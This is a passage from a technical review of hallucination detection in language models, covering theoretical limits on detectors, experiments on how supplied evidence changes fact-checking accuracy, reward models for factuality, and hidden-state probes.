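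The minimum error is different for faithfulness, because whether a source supports an answer depends only on the source and the answer. A detector that receives both has, in principle, all the information it needs. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proves that a program can carry out this check if it can compute what the evidence entails. It also argues that in the worst case no signal inside a generator can certify truth. In practice, some error is unavoidable because annotators disagree. If three out of five annotators would mark an answer as unsupported, even the best detector will disagree with a randomly chosen annotator 40% of the time.

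Similar limits apply to detectors that test a model's behaviour. *SIFT* (2026) examines whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. It proves that if two mechanisms respond identically to every test available to the detector, neither a larger detector nor more tests of the same kind can distinguish them.

### How much a closed-book detector can store

The definition of z matters most for closed-book detectors. If z were only the wording of a claim, the minimum error would be zero. An ideal detector would have memorised that "Oleander was born in Graz" is false, but actual detectors have limited memory.

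*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) treats judging factuality as membership testing, in which a program stores a set of facts in limited memory and must decide whether a given claim is one of them. When the facts follow no pattern and false claims greatly outnumber them, the program must reject some facts, accept some false claims, or do both. By a classical result, a program that never rejects a stored fact needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact to accept at most a fraction ε of false claims, which is 3.3 bits for 10% and 6.6 bits for 1%. With less memory, it can keep false acceptances that low only by rejecting some facts.

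This result explains why a closed-book detector can be wrong about facts that were in its training data. Under it, a detector has no advantage over a generator of the same size when both have to store the same arbitrary facts. The result doesn't predict the accuracy of a particular neural network, which may use its memory inefficiently.

### Learning from correct examples and from labelled errors

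The ideal detector described so far knows p(z), but a real one has to learn it from examples. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask which kinds of examples make this possible. They describe detection as a game against an opponent.

Each possible world is a set of true statements, and the detector has a list of candidate worlds, which may be infinite. The opponent secretly chooses the real world, K, from this list, and a set G containing everything the generator can output. The opponent then reveals the true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but every true statement must eventually appear. At each step, the detector can check whether particular statements are in G, then must decide whether everything in G is true or the generator hallucinates. The detector wins if its verdicts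 are all correct from some step onwards.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that, for a given list of worlds, a detector can always win this game exactly when the real world can be identified from the same examples. E. Mark Gold introduced this identification problem, known as language identification, in 1967. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that it is solvable only for lists that meet a certain condition, which few lists do.

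A standard example from that field shows the difficulty. Let the statements be the whole numbers from 1 upwards. In the first candidate world only 1 is true, in the next only 1 and 2, and so on, and in a final world every number is true. The generator can output every number, so it hallucinates in every world except the final one. The opponent repeats "1" until the detector's verdict is "hallucinates", which must happen eventually because 1 might be the only true statement. The opponent then does the same with "2", then "3", and so on. Every number eventually appears, so the real world is the final one, where the generator never hallucinates, but the detector has given the wrong verdict infinitely many times.

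(Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which each world contains the multiples of one number, and they state that detection is impossible there. This appears to be a slip, which doesn't affect the theorem. The greatest common divisor of the numbers revealed so far identifies the world as soon as its smallest member appears.)

The proof works in both directions. A program that can identify the real world can detect hallucinations by comparing the generator's outputs with it. Conversely, a program with a working detector can identify the real world by treating each candidate as if it were a generator. Examples from the real world eventually rule out any candidate that lacks a true statement, and the detector eventually flags any candidate that contains false ones. The first candidate on the list to pass both tests is the real world.

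If the detector also receives labelled errors, it can win for every countable list of worlds. In this second version of the game, the opponent goes through all possible statements, true and false, and labels each one. Whenever a statement is labelled "false", the detector checks whether the generator can output it. If so, the generator hallucinates. If the generator can output any false statement, the detector will eventually see that statement with its label.

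This strategy is more like looking up answers than learning to recognise errors. It works because the opponent eventually labels every statement the generator could produce, whereas a real detector trains on a few thousand examples and then has to judge new ones. The theorem also guarantees correct verdicts only "in the limit". It puts no bound on how many labels the detector needs before its verdicts become correct, and the detector can't tell when it has reached that point. A detector that has found no error after a million labels will call the generator reliable, and it may be wrong.

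Karbasi and colleagues leave for future work how many labelled errors are needed, how much computation detection takes, and whether it still works when some labels are wrong. Wrong labels can be common, as they were in the GPT-4 rewrites that Zhang and colleagues used for training. The game's result is also coarser than most users need, since a single false statement is enough for a generator to count as hallucinating. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a version in which the detector decides whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

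They present their results as theoretical support for training with expert feedback. The results support it only in part. Nearly all the detectors in the previous section were trained on labelled errors, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to them, but the positive result doesn't guarantee that any of them had enough labels.

### From generating text to judging it

A generator's own probabilities can also serve as a crude detector. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use this idea to relate a generator's error rate to the difficulty of judging whether a text is valid. They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

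They divide all plausible texts into a set of valid texts, V, and a set of errors, E. In their judging task, called Is-It-Valid, half of the test items are samples from the training data, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. The generator acts as a classifier by accepting a text as valid if it assigns the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For any generator,

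err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the generator outputs an error, and err_IIV is the error rate of the classifier made from the generator. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the share of the generator's outputs and the share of training texts that the classifier accepts.

The factor of 2 comes from the way the test mixes valid texts and errors. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the classifier wrongly accepts one, the generator assigns it a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_IIV. If the classifier wrongly rejects valid texts, the generator assigns each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, and so at most |V|/|E| to all of them together. But a well-calibrated generator must output texts below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training data. If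 it rarely outputs the valid ones, the rest of its output below the threshold must be errors.

For example, a question about a person's birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. "I don't know" is also valid, so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the classifier misjudges 20% of the test items and δ is 0.01, the generator's error rate is at least 0.40 − 0.005 − 0.01, or about 38%.

Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on errors for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a calibrated generator should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

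The result applies to base models, which are trained only to predict text. This training tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can make a model less calibrated, which weakens the bound. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed database or with a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know".

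The inequality gives a lower bound on the generator's errors, and err_IIV describes only the classifier built from the generator's own probabilities, so neither sets a minimum error rate for a separate detector. A detector with access to a register of births could reject every wrong date, even if the generator was wrong 38% of the time, because the register adds information to z. A closed-book detector trained on the same text as the generator has no such extra information. If a birthday is missing from that text, the detector cannot tell the correct date from a random wrong one, and it will be wrong half the time on an equal mixture of the two.

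The Is-It-Valid test also differs from the task detectors perform in use. Its errors are random, and many of them are ones a generator would almost never output. Real hallucinations are more likely to be errors to which the generator assigns a high probability, which the classifier in the proof accepts as valid.

Detection researchers sometimes cite theory of this kind to motivate detecting hallucinations after generation. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), for example, cites earlier work as showing that classifying hallucinations is fundamentally easier than generating text. Kalai and colleagues prove a comparison between the two tasks for calibrated generators, but both tasks can still be hard, as they are for unrecorded birthdays.

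### Whether a detector only moves the problem

Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that training a detector can't solve hallucination. Xu distinguishes errors of memory, in which a model contradicts its training data, from errors of generalisation, in which it extends what it has learned to a new case and gets it wrong. Developers can in principle correct errors of memory, but errors of generalisation are unavoidable in an open world, where future cases need not resemble past ones. A detector also has to generalise to new cases, so in Xu's view training one only moves the problem from the generator to the detector.

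The argument shows that no trained detector will be infallible, but not how often detectors will fail. Xu accepts that detectors can reduce certain kinds of mistakes. If a generator makes errors in 20% of its answers and a detector catches three quarters of those answers, only 5% of all answers contain an undetected error.

The generator and the detector may also have to generalise in different ways. To state Oleander's birthplace, a generator needs a fact about her that it can't infer from the birthplaces of other artists. A detector with the dictionary entry only needs the general ability to compare two texts. Developers can also update the dictionary without retraining the detector. Xu's argument is therefore strongest against closed-book detectors. Detectors that use evidence still depend partly on retrieval, and their ability to compare texts doesn't always transfer to new data, as measured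 failures show.

Checking a claim isn't always easier than generating one. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) observes that some false claims are easy to detect because they break the rules of arithmetic or contradict a cited source, while checking others takes as much expertise as producing the right answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) concludes that comparison with outside evidence is the most direct check for false facts that a generator has learned and repeats confidently.

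Gutiérrez calculates what happens when several detectors check the same claims but share a blind spot, meaning a group of errors that none of them can detect. Suppose a fraction α of the claims are false, a fraction c of these fall in the blind spot, and each detector independently catches a fraction s of the rest. If m detectors check every claim and someone removes or repairs each false claim they flag, the fraction of the original claims that remain false is

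α[c + (1 − c)(1 − s)^m]

The table uses invented values: 20% of claims are false, 30% of those are in the blind spot, and each detector catches 60% of the other false claims. Each detector also wrongly flags 5% of true claims, again independently.

| Number of detectors | Claims that remain false | Flagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 68% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 53% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 30% |

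Adding detectors can't bring the share of false claims below 6%, because that share lies in the blind spot (0.2 × 0.3), and false alarms accumulate with each addition. Getting below 6% requires something that can detect the errors in the blind spot, such as a new source of evidence, a human expert or a model trained on independent data. The formula turns the general question of whether checking is easier into quantities that researchers can measure, although c is hard to estimate without a check that doesn't share the blind spot.

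### Supervisors with a limited budget for checking

Even when evidence exists, finding it may take more resources than are available. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) considers a supervisor, either a person or a program, that rewards a generator for its answers. If checking an answer fits within a budget B, the supervisor finds out whether it is right. Otherwise, the supervisor has only the question and the answer.

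One of Mason and Anand's examples is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest generator should report the study's conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. Suppose the generator gives a plausible conclusion, and finding out whether the study exists would require more than B. The supervisor then has the same information in both cases and must give the same reward. Mason and Anand prove that no training method relying on these rewards can teach a generator of any size to give that answer when the study exists and decline when it doesn't.

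This is the same kind of limit as the minimum-error bound, with a z that contains no result from a check. Mason and Anand don't prove it, but a detector trained on such a supervisor's verdicts will learn how the supervisor guesses about claims that take a lot of effort to check, rather than whether those claims are true. Careful annotation can avoid this problem. Mason and Anand limit their result to supervision while a system is in use, because annotators who prepare a dataset in advance can spend much longer on each example.

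Adding more judges doesn't help if each one receives only the output of the judge before it, because no new information enters the chain. The proof doesn't cover a later judge that also reads the original answer or looks something up.

The theorem concerns answers that the supervisor can't tell apart, and many fabrications are easier to detect. Mason and Anand prompted models from four families to rate their confidence in their answers. The ratings were highest for fabrications, so they predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.28 to 0.36. Reversing the ratings would give an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72, so they still carry information about correctness.

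They also measured how best to choose which responses to check when only some can be checked. Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered 200 questions, half of which had no knowable answer. A supervisor then checked 10%, 20% or 30% of the responses and replaced any fabrications it found with an admission that the system couldn't answer. The table gives the percentage of responses that were acceptable afterwards. Entropy measures how evenly the generator spread its probability over possible next tokens, so a high value indicates uncertainty.

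| How the supervisor chose responses to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 79.2 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| Entropy | 81.7 | 86.7 | 90.2 |
| Entropy, plus a lookup for citations | 81.1 | 87.7 | 91.8 |

Without any checks, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. If every error found counts as fixed, checking a random 10% of responses would add about 2.4 points, and checking 10% that were all wrong would add 10. Choosing by length added 3.4 points and choosing by entropy added 5.9. Entropy failed on citations because it was lower for invented references than for real ones. Mason and Anand added the lookup to check whether a cited work exists, since the generator's uncertainty can't establish that.

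## Experiments that change the evidence a detector receives

The minimum-error bound implies that an ideal detector never does worse with more evidence, but a real one can. To measure how evidence affects a detector's accuracy, researchers test it on the same claims with no evidence, with text retrieved by search, and with text known to settle each claim.

### A classifier trained with and without evidence

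V, Prabhu and Anand (2025) ran this comparison on a trained classifier in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*. Their dataset, QuanTemp++, has about 15,000 claims about quantities or dates, taken from fact-checking websites. Each claim is labelled true, false or conflicting, which means partly true and partly false. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an encoder already trained on NLI, separately for each kind of input and tested it on 2,495 claims. The figures are percentages.

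| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | F1, true | F1, false | F1, conflicting | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 63.2 | 24.71 | 79.93 | 47.37 | 61.53 | 50.67 |
| Claim and web snippets | 65.25 | 47.76 | 79.92 | 49.67 | 66.56 | 59.11 |
| Claim and the fact-checker's article | 69.66 | 56.86 | 82.92 | 48.79 | 69.79 | 62.85 |

Web snippets raised macro-F1 by 8.4 points, and the fact-checker's article explaining the verdict raised it by 12.2. Accuracy rose much less. The two-point gain from snippets could be chance, because each accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about two points on a test of this size.

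Almost all the improvement was on true claims. About 57% of the test claims are false, so a classifier without evidence can score well by predicting "false" more often, but it then misses most of the true ones. Answering "false" every time would give 57.0% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 24.2%.

The claim-only classifier beat that constant answer by six points of accuracy, using only the wording of the claims and whatever knowledge RoBERTa had stored. V and colleagues trained this classifier on claims alone, whereas Chundru and Biswas removed the source only at test time, from a detector that had learned to use one. Training without the source gives a fairer estimate of what a detector can do without evidence. Researchers also use claim-only classifiers to test datasets for shortcuts.

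The snippets were better than a deployed detector would probably get, because GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the search queries with access to the fact-checker's article, which wouldn't exist yet for a new claim. V and colleagues did exclude more than 150 fact-checking sites and everything published after the claim. They also ran a more realistic version, in which a retriever searched all 165,700 collected snippets. Macro-F1 was 55.3% when the claim itself was the query and 57.3% when a small model wrote queries from the claim. Evidence found without the article's help therefore raised macro-F1 by about 5 to 7 points.

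When the claim itself was the search query, F1 on true claims rose to 53.4%, but F1 on conflicting claims fell to 31.0%, compared with 47.4% for the claim-only classifier. V and colleagues suggest that a single query returns snippets too similar to cover both sides of a conflicting claim.

Missing evidence can't explain most of the remaining errors, because the classifier was still wrong about 30% of the claims when it had the article that gave the reasons for the label. Queries based on the article found 54% of the relevant snippets in the top ten results, compared with 32% for the claim itself, but macro-F1 rose by only 3.6 points. V and colleagues attribute this to models' poor grasp of numbers in text, such as ranges and thresholds. Length may have mattered too, since RoBERTa accepts only 512 tokens and many fact-checking articles are longer.

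Training on the labels mattered about as much as having evidence. GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted with a few worked examples and given the same articles, had a macro-F1 of 53.4%, less than three points above the RoBERTa model that received no evidence.

### The passage that settles a claim

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) varied the evidence in smaller steps. They had eleven language models answer 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, then split the answers into claims. The false claims are therefore hallucinations that occurred naturally. Three professional annotators checked each claim against up to ten web pages from approved sites, such as those of ministries and newspapers. They marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and recorded the passage on which they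 based their decision.

Six prompted models then classified 1,738 claims. Four are open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the others are GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the "page" condition, a model received up to 6,000 characters of the page around the deciding passage. In the "candidates" condition, it received a 600-character excerpt from every page the annotators had seen, one of which contained the deciding passage. The table gives macro-F1 scores, and random guessing would score 0.313.

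| Model | Closed-book | Passage | Page | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.444 | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.463 | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.622 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.485 | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.490 | 0.724 | 0.629 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |

The deciding passage raised every model's score by 0.15 to 0.27. Sonnet 5 had the highest closed-book score and gained the least. Closed-book scores spanned 0.16, but scores with the passage were within 0.08 of each other, so the passage made up for much of the difference in stored knowledge.

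However, the closed-book scores understate the models' knowledge. Annotators labelled a claim "not enough information" when the ten pages they had were insufficient to judge it, and a model that hasn't seen those pages can't determine when this label applies. If it correctly classifies such a claim as true, it still loses points. The label applies to 559 of the 1,738 claims, and its F1 makes up a third of the macro-F1.

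The models' scores spread out again when they had to find the relevant passage. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 scored almost as well with ten excerpts as with one page. Llama-3.1-Swallow fell almost to its closed-book level even though its input contained the text that settled the claim, so supplying evidence isn't enough if the detector can't pick out the relevant part.

Adding text that contains no evidence can reduce performance more than supplying a long page. Niwa and colleagues also added the original question and the complete answer to the prompt, and told the models to judge only the one claim. With the deciding passage provided, LLM-jp-4's macro-F1 fell from 0.741 to 0.370, and the share of claims it labelled as supported rose from 54% to 93%. The other open models' scores also fell sharply, while GPT-5.1's fell by 0.06 and Sonnet 5's by 0.01. Niwa and colleagues suggest that the open models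 treated the rest of the answer as evidence for the claim. Many trained detectors also receive the whole answer, although training on labelled examples would at least penalise them for trusting it.

### When retrieved text makes verdicts worse

In Niwa and colleagues' experiment, the evidence always included the deciding passage, but real searches often miss it. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on two small samples. One has 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims from fact-checking sites. The other has 55 claims from ClimateCheck, a set of social-media claims about climate that the model had to check against scientific abstracts.

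The prompt stayed the same while the evidence changed. The researchers retrieved evidence with TF-IDF, a simple method that ranks texts by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. The gold evidence came from the datasets' human annotators. Each cell gives accuracy, then macro-F1, in per cent.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 / 69.0 | 69.1 / 60.3 |
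| Retrieved text | 38.1 / 36.6 | 60.0 / 59.6 |
| Gold evidence | 87.3 / 71.2 | 70.9 / 63.1 |

On AVeriTeC, the model judged 51 claims correctly without evidence, 24 with retrieved text and 55 with gold evidence. With retrieved text, it misjudged at least 27 claims that it had judged correctly without evidence, far too many to be chance. Gold evidence added only four correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and one on ClimateCheck, so these samples can't show that it was better than no evidence.

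The model presumably still had the knowledge behind its 51 correct verdicts and was more likely following instructions. The prompts that Usmanova and colleagues wrote for other models in the same study define "not enough information" as the verdict for insufficient evidence. If the prompt for Opus did the same, an irrelevant document would call for that verdict even when the model knew the answer. The verdict would be correct as a judgement of faithfulness to the document, but the benchmark scores only factuality and would mark it wrong. The closed-book score may also be inflated, because AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks that could be in the model's training data.

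Letting the model ask for another search recovered little accuracy. The model asked for one on 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims, and accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6%. On ClimateCheck, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 56.4%.

Retrieved text didn't always lower accuracy. Usmanova and colleagues also tested two Llama 3.1 models on full test sets, with text retrieved by BM25, another word-matching method. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

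| Model | AVeriTeC, claim only | AVeriTeC, retrieved text | ClimateCheck, claim only | ClimateCheck, retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 31.0 | 52.6 | 52.6 | 28.2 |
| Llama 70B | 64.0 | 70.8 | 53.9 | 34.5 |

The losses on ClimateCheck may reflect the weakness of word matching. The posts contain slang and hashtags, while the abstracts are formal, so a claim and its gold evidence share about half as many words, relative to their combined vocabulary, as in AVeriTeC. On AVeriTeC, retrieved text helped both Llama models but hurt Opus. The retrieval method and the sample differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with the idea that a model that gets less right on its own has less accuracy to lose by following an imperfect document. Replacing retrieved text with gold evidence raised the accuracy of both Llama models by 14 to 22 points on all four datasets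 in the study.

### What carries over to trained detectors

Both studies used prompted models, and the most striking result is based on 63 claims. The direction of the main effect should still carry over to trained detectors, since the RoBERTa classifiers in QuanTemp++ also did best with the most informative text.

The effect sizes probably don't carry over from Opus 4.8 to a small trained encoder. The encoder stores far fewer facts and would recognise fewer claims unaided. But it also learns label frequencies from its training data, such as that most claims on fact-checking sites are false, which a prompted model has to guess. Its claim-only score therefore reflects both stored facts and label frequencies, and is a weaker measure of knowledge than a prompted model's score.

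Bad passages should do less harm to a detector that was trained on the same imperfect search results it will receive in use, because it can learn how much weight to give them. Training doesn't teach a detector to ignore a passage if every training claim comes with one that settles it. The RoBERTa classifier trained on web snippets did perform better with them overall. A direct test would give web snippets to the classifier trained on fact-checkers' articles and measure how much its performance dropped.

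### A scoring head that failed with evidence in its input

A trained detector can also fail because it has learned the wrong thing from good evidence. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, set out to replace VeriScore, a claim-splitting pipeline that takes about 100 seconds per answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on VeriScore's verdicts. Their model receives an answer and about 4,000 tokens of web search results, and writes out a list of claims, each labelled as supported or unsupported. A formula then turns the list into a score. If the answer contains C verifiable claims, S of them are supported, and K is the median number of claims per answer, then

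P = S / C

R = min(1, C / K)

score = 2PR / (P + R)

R keeps a generator from getting a high score by writing only one safe sentence. If K is 20 and an answer has 16 claims, 12 of them supported, then P is 0.75, R is 0.80 and the score is 0.77.

To save more time, Rajendhran and colleagues tried a regression head that outputs the score directly. They attached it either to the last token's vector or to a learned weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. They also tried freezing the language model, and adding a second loss that trained the model to write out the claims. The best version reached 75% accuracy on the training data, 55% on the validation data and 45% on the test data. They abandoned the idea because its scores correlated poorly with VeriScore's.

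The 30-point fall means that much of what the head had learned applied only to the training answers. Incomplete evidence may also have contributed to the low test result. VeriScore searched the web for each claim, but the head received results from searches for each sentence, and for about 40% of the claims the two searches returned no pages in common. However, the model that wrote out its claims had the same gaps in its evidence, and its scores still correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80, so the evidence was good enough for a much better detector.

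The head may have failed because a single number per answer doesn't identify the unsupported claims, a weakness shared by whole-answer labels for training span detectors. But the head still failed when the added loss provided labels for individual claims. It may also have failed because it had to find, check and count about 20 claims in one pass, while the other model could write out each step. Single-number detectors such as HHEM work when they only have to compare a summary with its source, so the failure is specific to this harder task and to training sets of about 9,000 answers.

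Writing out the claims didn't remove all errors either. When the first author checked 401 claims by hand, 8.5% had the wrong label. About three quarters of these errors were unsupported claims that the model had labeled as supported, often because the evidence described a similar event at another time or place.

### Errors that remain when the evidence is complete

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) follows the evidence through a whole fact-checking system to see where verdicts go wrong. The system searches a store of passages, selects up to eight and prompts the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model for a verdict. A set of rules then replaces the verdict with "not enough information" if it seems poorly grounded. The test used 193 Wikipedia-based claims from the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 datasets and 100 claims from AVeriTeC.

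To make the search easy, they first filled the stores only with evidence that human annotators had selected. One search retrieved the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but the system still got 62 of the 228 wrong. The model had the complete evidence in its input for 56 of those 62 claims and only part of it for two. The other four were technical failures such as malformed output.

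In 33 of the 56 errors, the system answered "not enough information" when the correct verdict was "supported" or "refuted". The rules produced 18 of these answers. One rule, meant for claims that report someone's words, also applied to a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", because "states" was treated as a verb. In five cases, the model reached the right verdict in its reasoning but entered the opposite in its verdict field, and the rules could only replace the contradiction with an abstention. The rules overturned ten correct verdicts in total, so the model's own verdict was already wrong in at least 46 of the 56 errors.

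The model itself abstained in the other 15 cases. Given a passage that calls *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film, it didn't reject the claim that the film is horror. On AVeriTeC, it failed to check a percentage by dividing one stated number by another. It also didn't reject stories that, according to the evidence, had started on satirical or fake news sites. In some of these cases, the model and the annotators disagreed about the standard of proof, since a science-fiction film can also be a horror film. A fine-tuned detector could learn the annotators' standard from its labels, as the encoders in the SciHal competition seem to have done, but the arithmetic would still be difficult.

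Larger models had similar problems. Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same passages to ten models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. Every model gave "not enough information" as its final verdict on some of the 215 claims that had a definite label. The number of such verdicts ranged from 17 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen to 82 for another model, and the 122-billion-parameter Qwen gave 28. Some of these verdicts may have been justified, because the researchers didn't check in this test whether the passages contained all the necessary evidence.

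They then replaced the small stores with complete collections. With 20.8 million Wikipedia passages to search, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER and from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0. The system got 101 of the 128 claims that had evidence right under both conditions. The loss was on the 65 claims that annotators had labelled as lacking evidence, where the number correct fell from 49 to 14.

For most of those 65 claims, the small store contained nothing on the subject, so abstaining was easy. The full store contained related passages, and the model usually gave a definite verdict. Either the model inferred more from those passages than they support, or Wikipedia contains evidence that the annotators missed.

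On AVeriTeC, where the evidence itself changed, accuracy fell from 65% to 36%. The small stores held questions and answers written by annotators, and the answers can state the fact-checker's conclusion outright. The full stores held archived web pages, and they contained all of the annotators' cited pages for only 39 of 99 claims. Usmanova and colleagues also used these questions and answers as their gold evidence for AVeriTeC, which probably made their 87.3% higher than it would have been with ordinary documents.

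Procedures that let the system search again used roughly two to ten times as many model calls but were not clearly more accurate with either kind of store. Accuracy differences of a few points between procedures mean little, because 20 of the 293 verdicts changed when Pavlíček and colleagues repeated a run on the small stores with identical inputs. They had also used all these claims while developing the system, so the accuracies may not apply to new claims.

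Usmanova and colleagues call retrieval the main bottleneck, while most of Pavlíček and colleagues' errors in the small stores came after retrieval had succeeded. The two findings are compatible because retrieval was unlikely to fail in such small stores. The results from the full stores don't settle how much poor retrieval lowers accuracy. Of the 128 Wikipedia claims that had evidence, the model received the complete evidence for 109, down from 127 with the small store, but accuracy on these claims stayed the same. Accuracy fell sharply on AVeriTeC, but the form of the evidence had changed as well as the difficulty of the search. Some errors remain even with good evidence. With annotators' evidence from AVeriTeC, Opus 4.8 judged about 87% of its sample correctly, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen judged about 71% of a different sample correctly before the rules were applied.

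### Storing the knowledge in the parameters

Developers can try to train the necessary knowledge into the detector instead of supplying evidence with every claim. In *FactKB*, Feng, Balachandran and colleagues (2023) trained an encoder on text made from knowledge bases, which are databases of facts about entities and the relations between them, and then fine-tuned it on summaries labelled for factual errors. The resulting detector outperformed earlier ones on two news datasets and on three scientific datasets from outside its training domain, and it was better at finding wrong entities and relations. It still received the source text, so the extra training may have taught it to compare entities and relations more carefully without giving it many facts that it could recall unaided.

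Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector that receives no evidence. It serves as a reward model, which scores a generator's outputs during training so that the generator learns to produce more of the high-scoring kind. To create its training labels, the researchers, who work at Baidu, proceeded as follows:

1. They sampled eight answers to each question from the generator they wanted to improve.
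2. A small model extracted the individual claims from these answers.
3. For each claim, software retrieved ten documents from a copy of Wikipedia, and a verifier model labelled the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.
4. They trained the reward model on the supported and refuted claims.

After that, the reward model gives each claim a score from 0 to 1 without looking anything up, and an answer's reward is the average of its claims' scores. The system therefore uses evidence only to make the labels. Li and colleagues combined this reward with a second one based on a checklist of facts that the generator had stated in its samples and the verifier had confirmed. Computing both rewards took 57 seconds per answer and required no searches, while FActScore took 198 seconds and about 52 searches.

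The table shows results for the generator, Qwen2.5-14B, on two benchmarks of long answers. Precision is the share of its claims that a separate retrieval-based check supported, and recall measures how much factual content the answers covered.

| Rewards used in training | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.685 | 0.614 |
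| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 0.793 | 0.633 |
| Truthfulness and checklist | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.776 |

Because the final check used retrieval, the higher precision is a real improvement, and the reward model's scores must have carried some information about truth. But the reward model may have learned only that some types of claim, such as those about exact dates or minor people, are often wrong. The generator could then have raised its precision by avoiding such claims. The collapse in recall on LongWiki fits this explanation, as does the judges' preference for the generator's answers in only 37% of comparisons on LongFact, against 95% for the generator trained with both rewards. However, recall on LongFact didn't fall, so avoidance may not fully explain the higher precision. Measuring how well the reward model separates true from false versions of the same claim, such as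 "born in Linz" and "born in Graz", would help to show whether its scores reflect individual facts or only the type of claim.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a generator's knowledge may be incomplete or wrong, and that their method isn't meant to teach it new facts. They rely on the Wikipedia labels to correct some of its mistakes. Those labels come from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia, so they can become outdated. When the facts change, someone has to collect new labels and retrain the reward model, whereas a detector that reads evidence only needs a newer document.

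## What probes on hidden states detect

A closed-book detector may be able to use the facts stored in the generator instead of storing them itself. As the generator writes, each of its layers computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. If these vectors differ between a learned fact and a guess, a small classifier, called a probe, may be able to tell the two apart even when both read equally well. The probe adds almost no computation because the generator already computes the hidden states.

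### Building a probe

To build a probe, a developer runs labelled outputs through a language model and saves the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token position. The developer then fits a logistic regression to the saved vectors:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of a hallucination. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. If h has 4,096 numbers, as in many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probe has 4,097 trainable parameters.

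What a probe can detect is limited by the position of the token it reads. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes probes that read the hidden state just before the answer begins from probes that read the second-to-last token after the model has processed the answer. An early probe could stop a bad answer before the generator writes it, but it gives the same score whatever the answer is. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) compared positions in models that were reading other models' answers. AUROC was 0.52 just before the answer, 0.63 to 0.70 at the second-to-last token, and 0.73 to 0.80 when averaging over all the answer's tokens. A generator's own state before it answers may be more informative, since it could reflect whether the generator is about to guess.

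The best layer to probe is often near the middle. Early layers mostly represent wording, and the last ones prepare the next token. In the same experiments, probing the final layer instead of a middle one lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08.

A probe can also memorise its training examples. When Rathmayr and colleagues fitted one to 15,090 answers, with 5,120 numbers per hidden state, AUROC was 0.9995 on the training data but 0.80 on the test data. Compressing each vector to 512 numbers raised test AUROC to 0.89, and a stronger penalty on large weights worked about as well.

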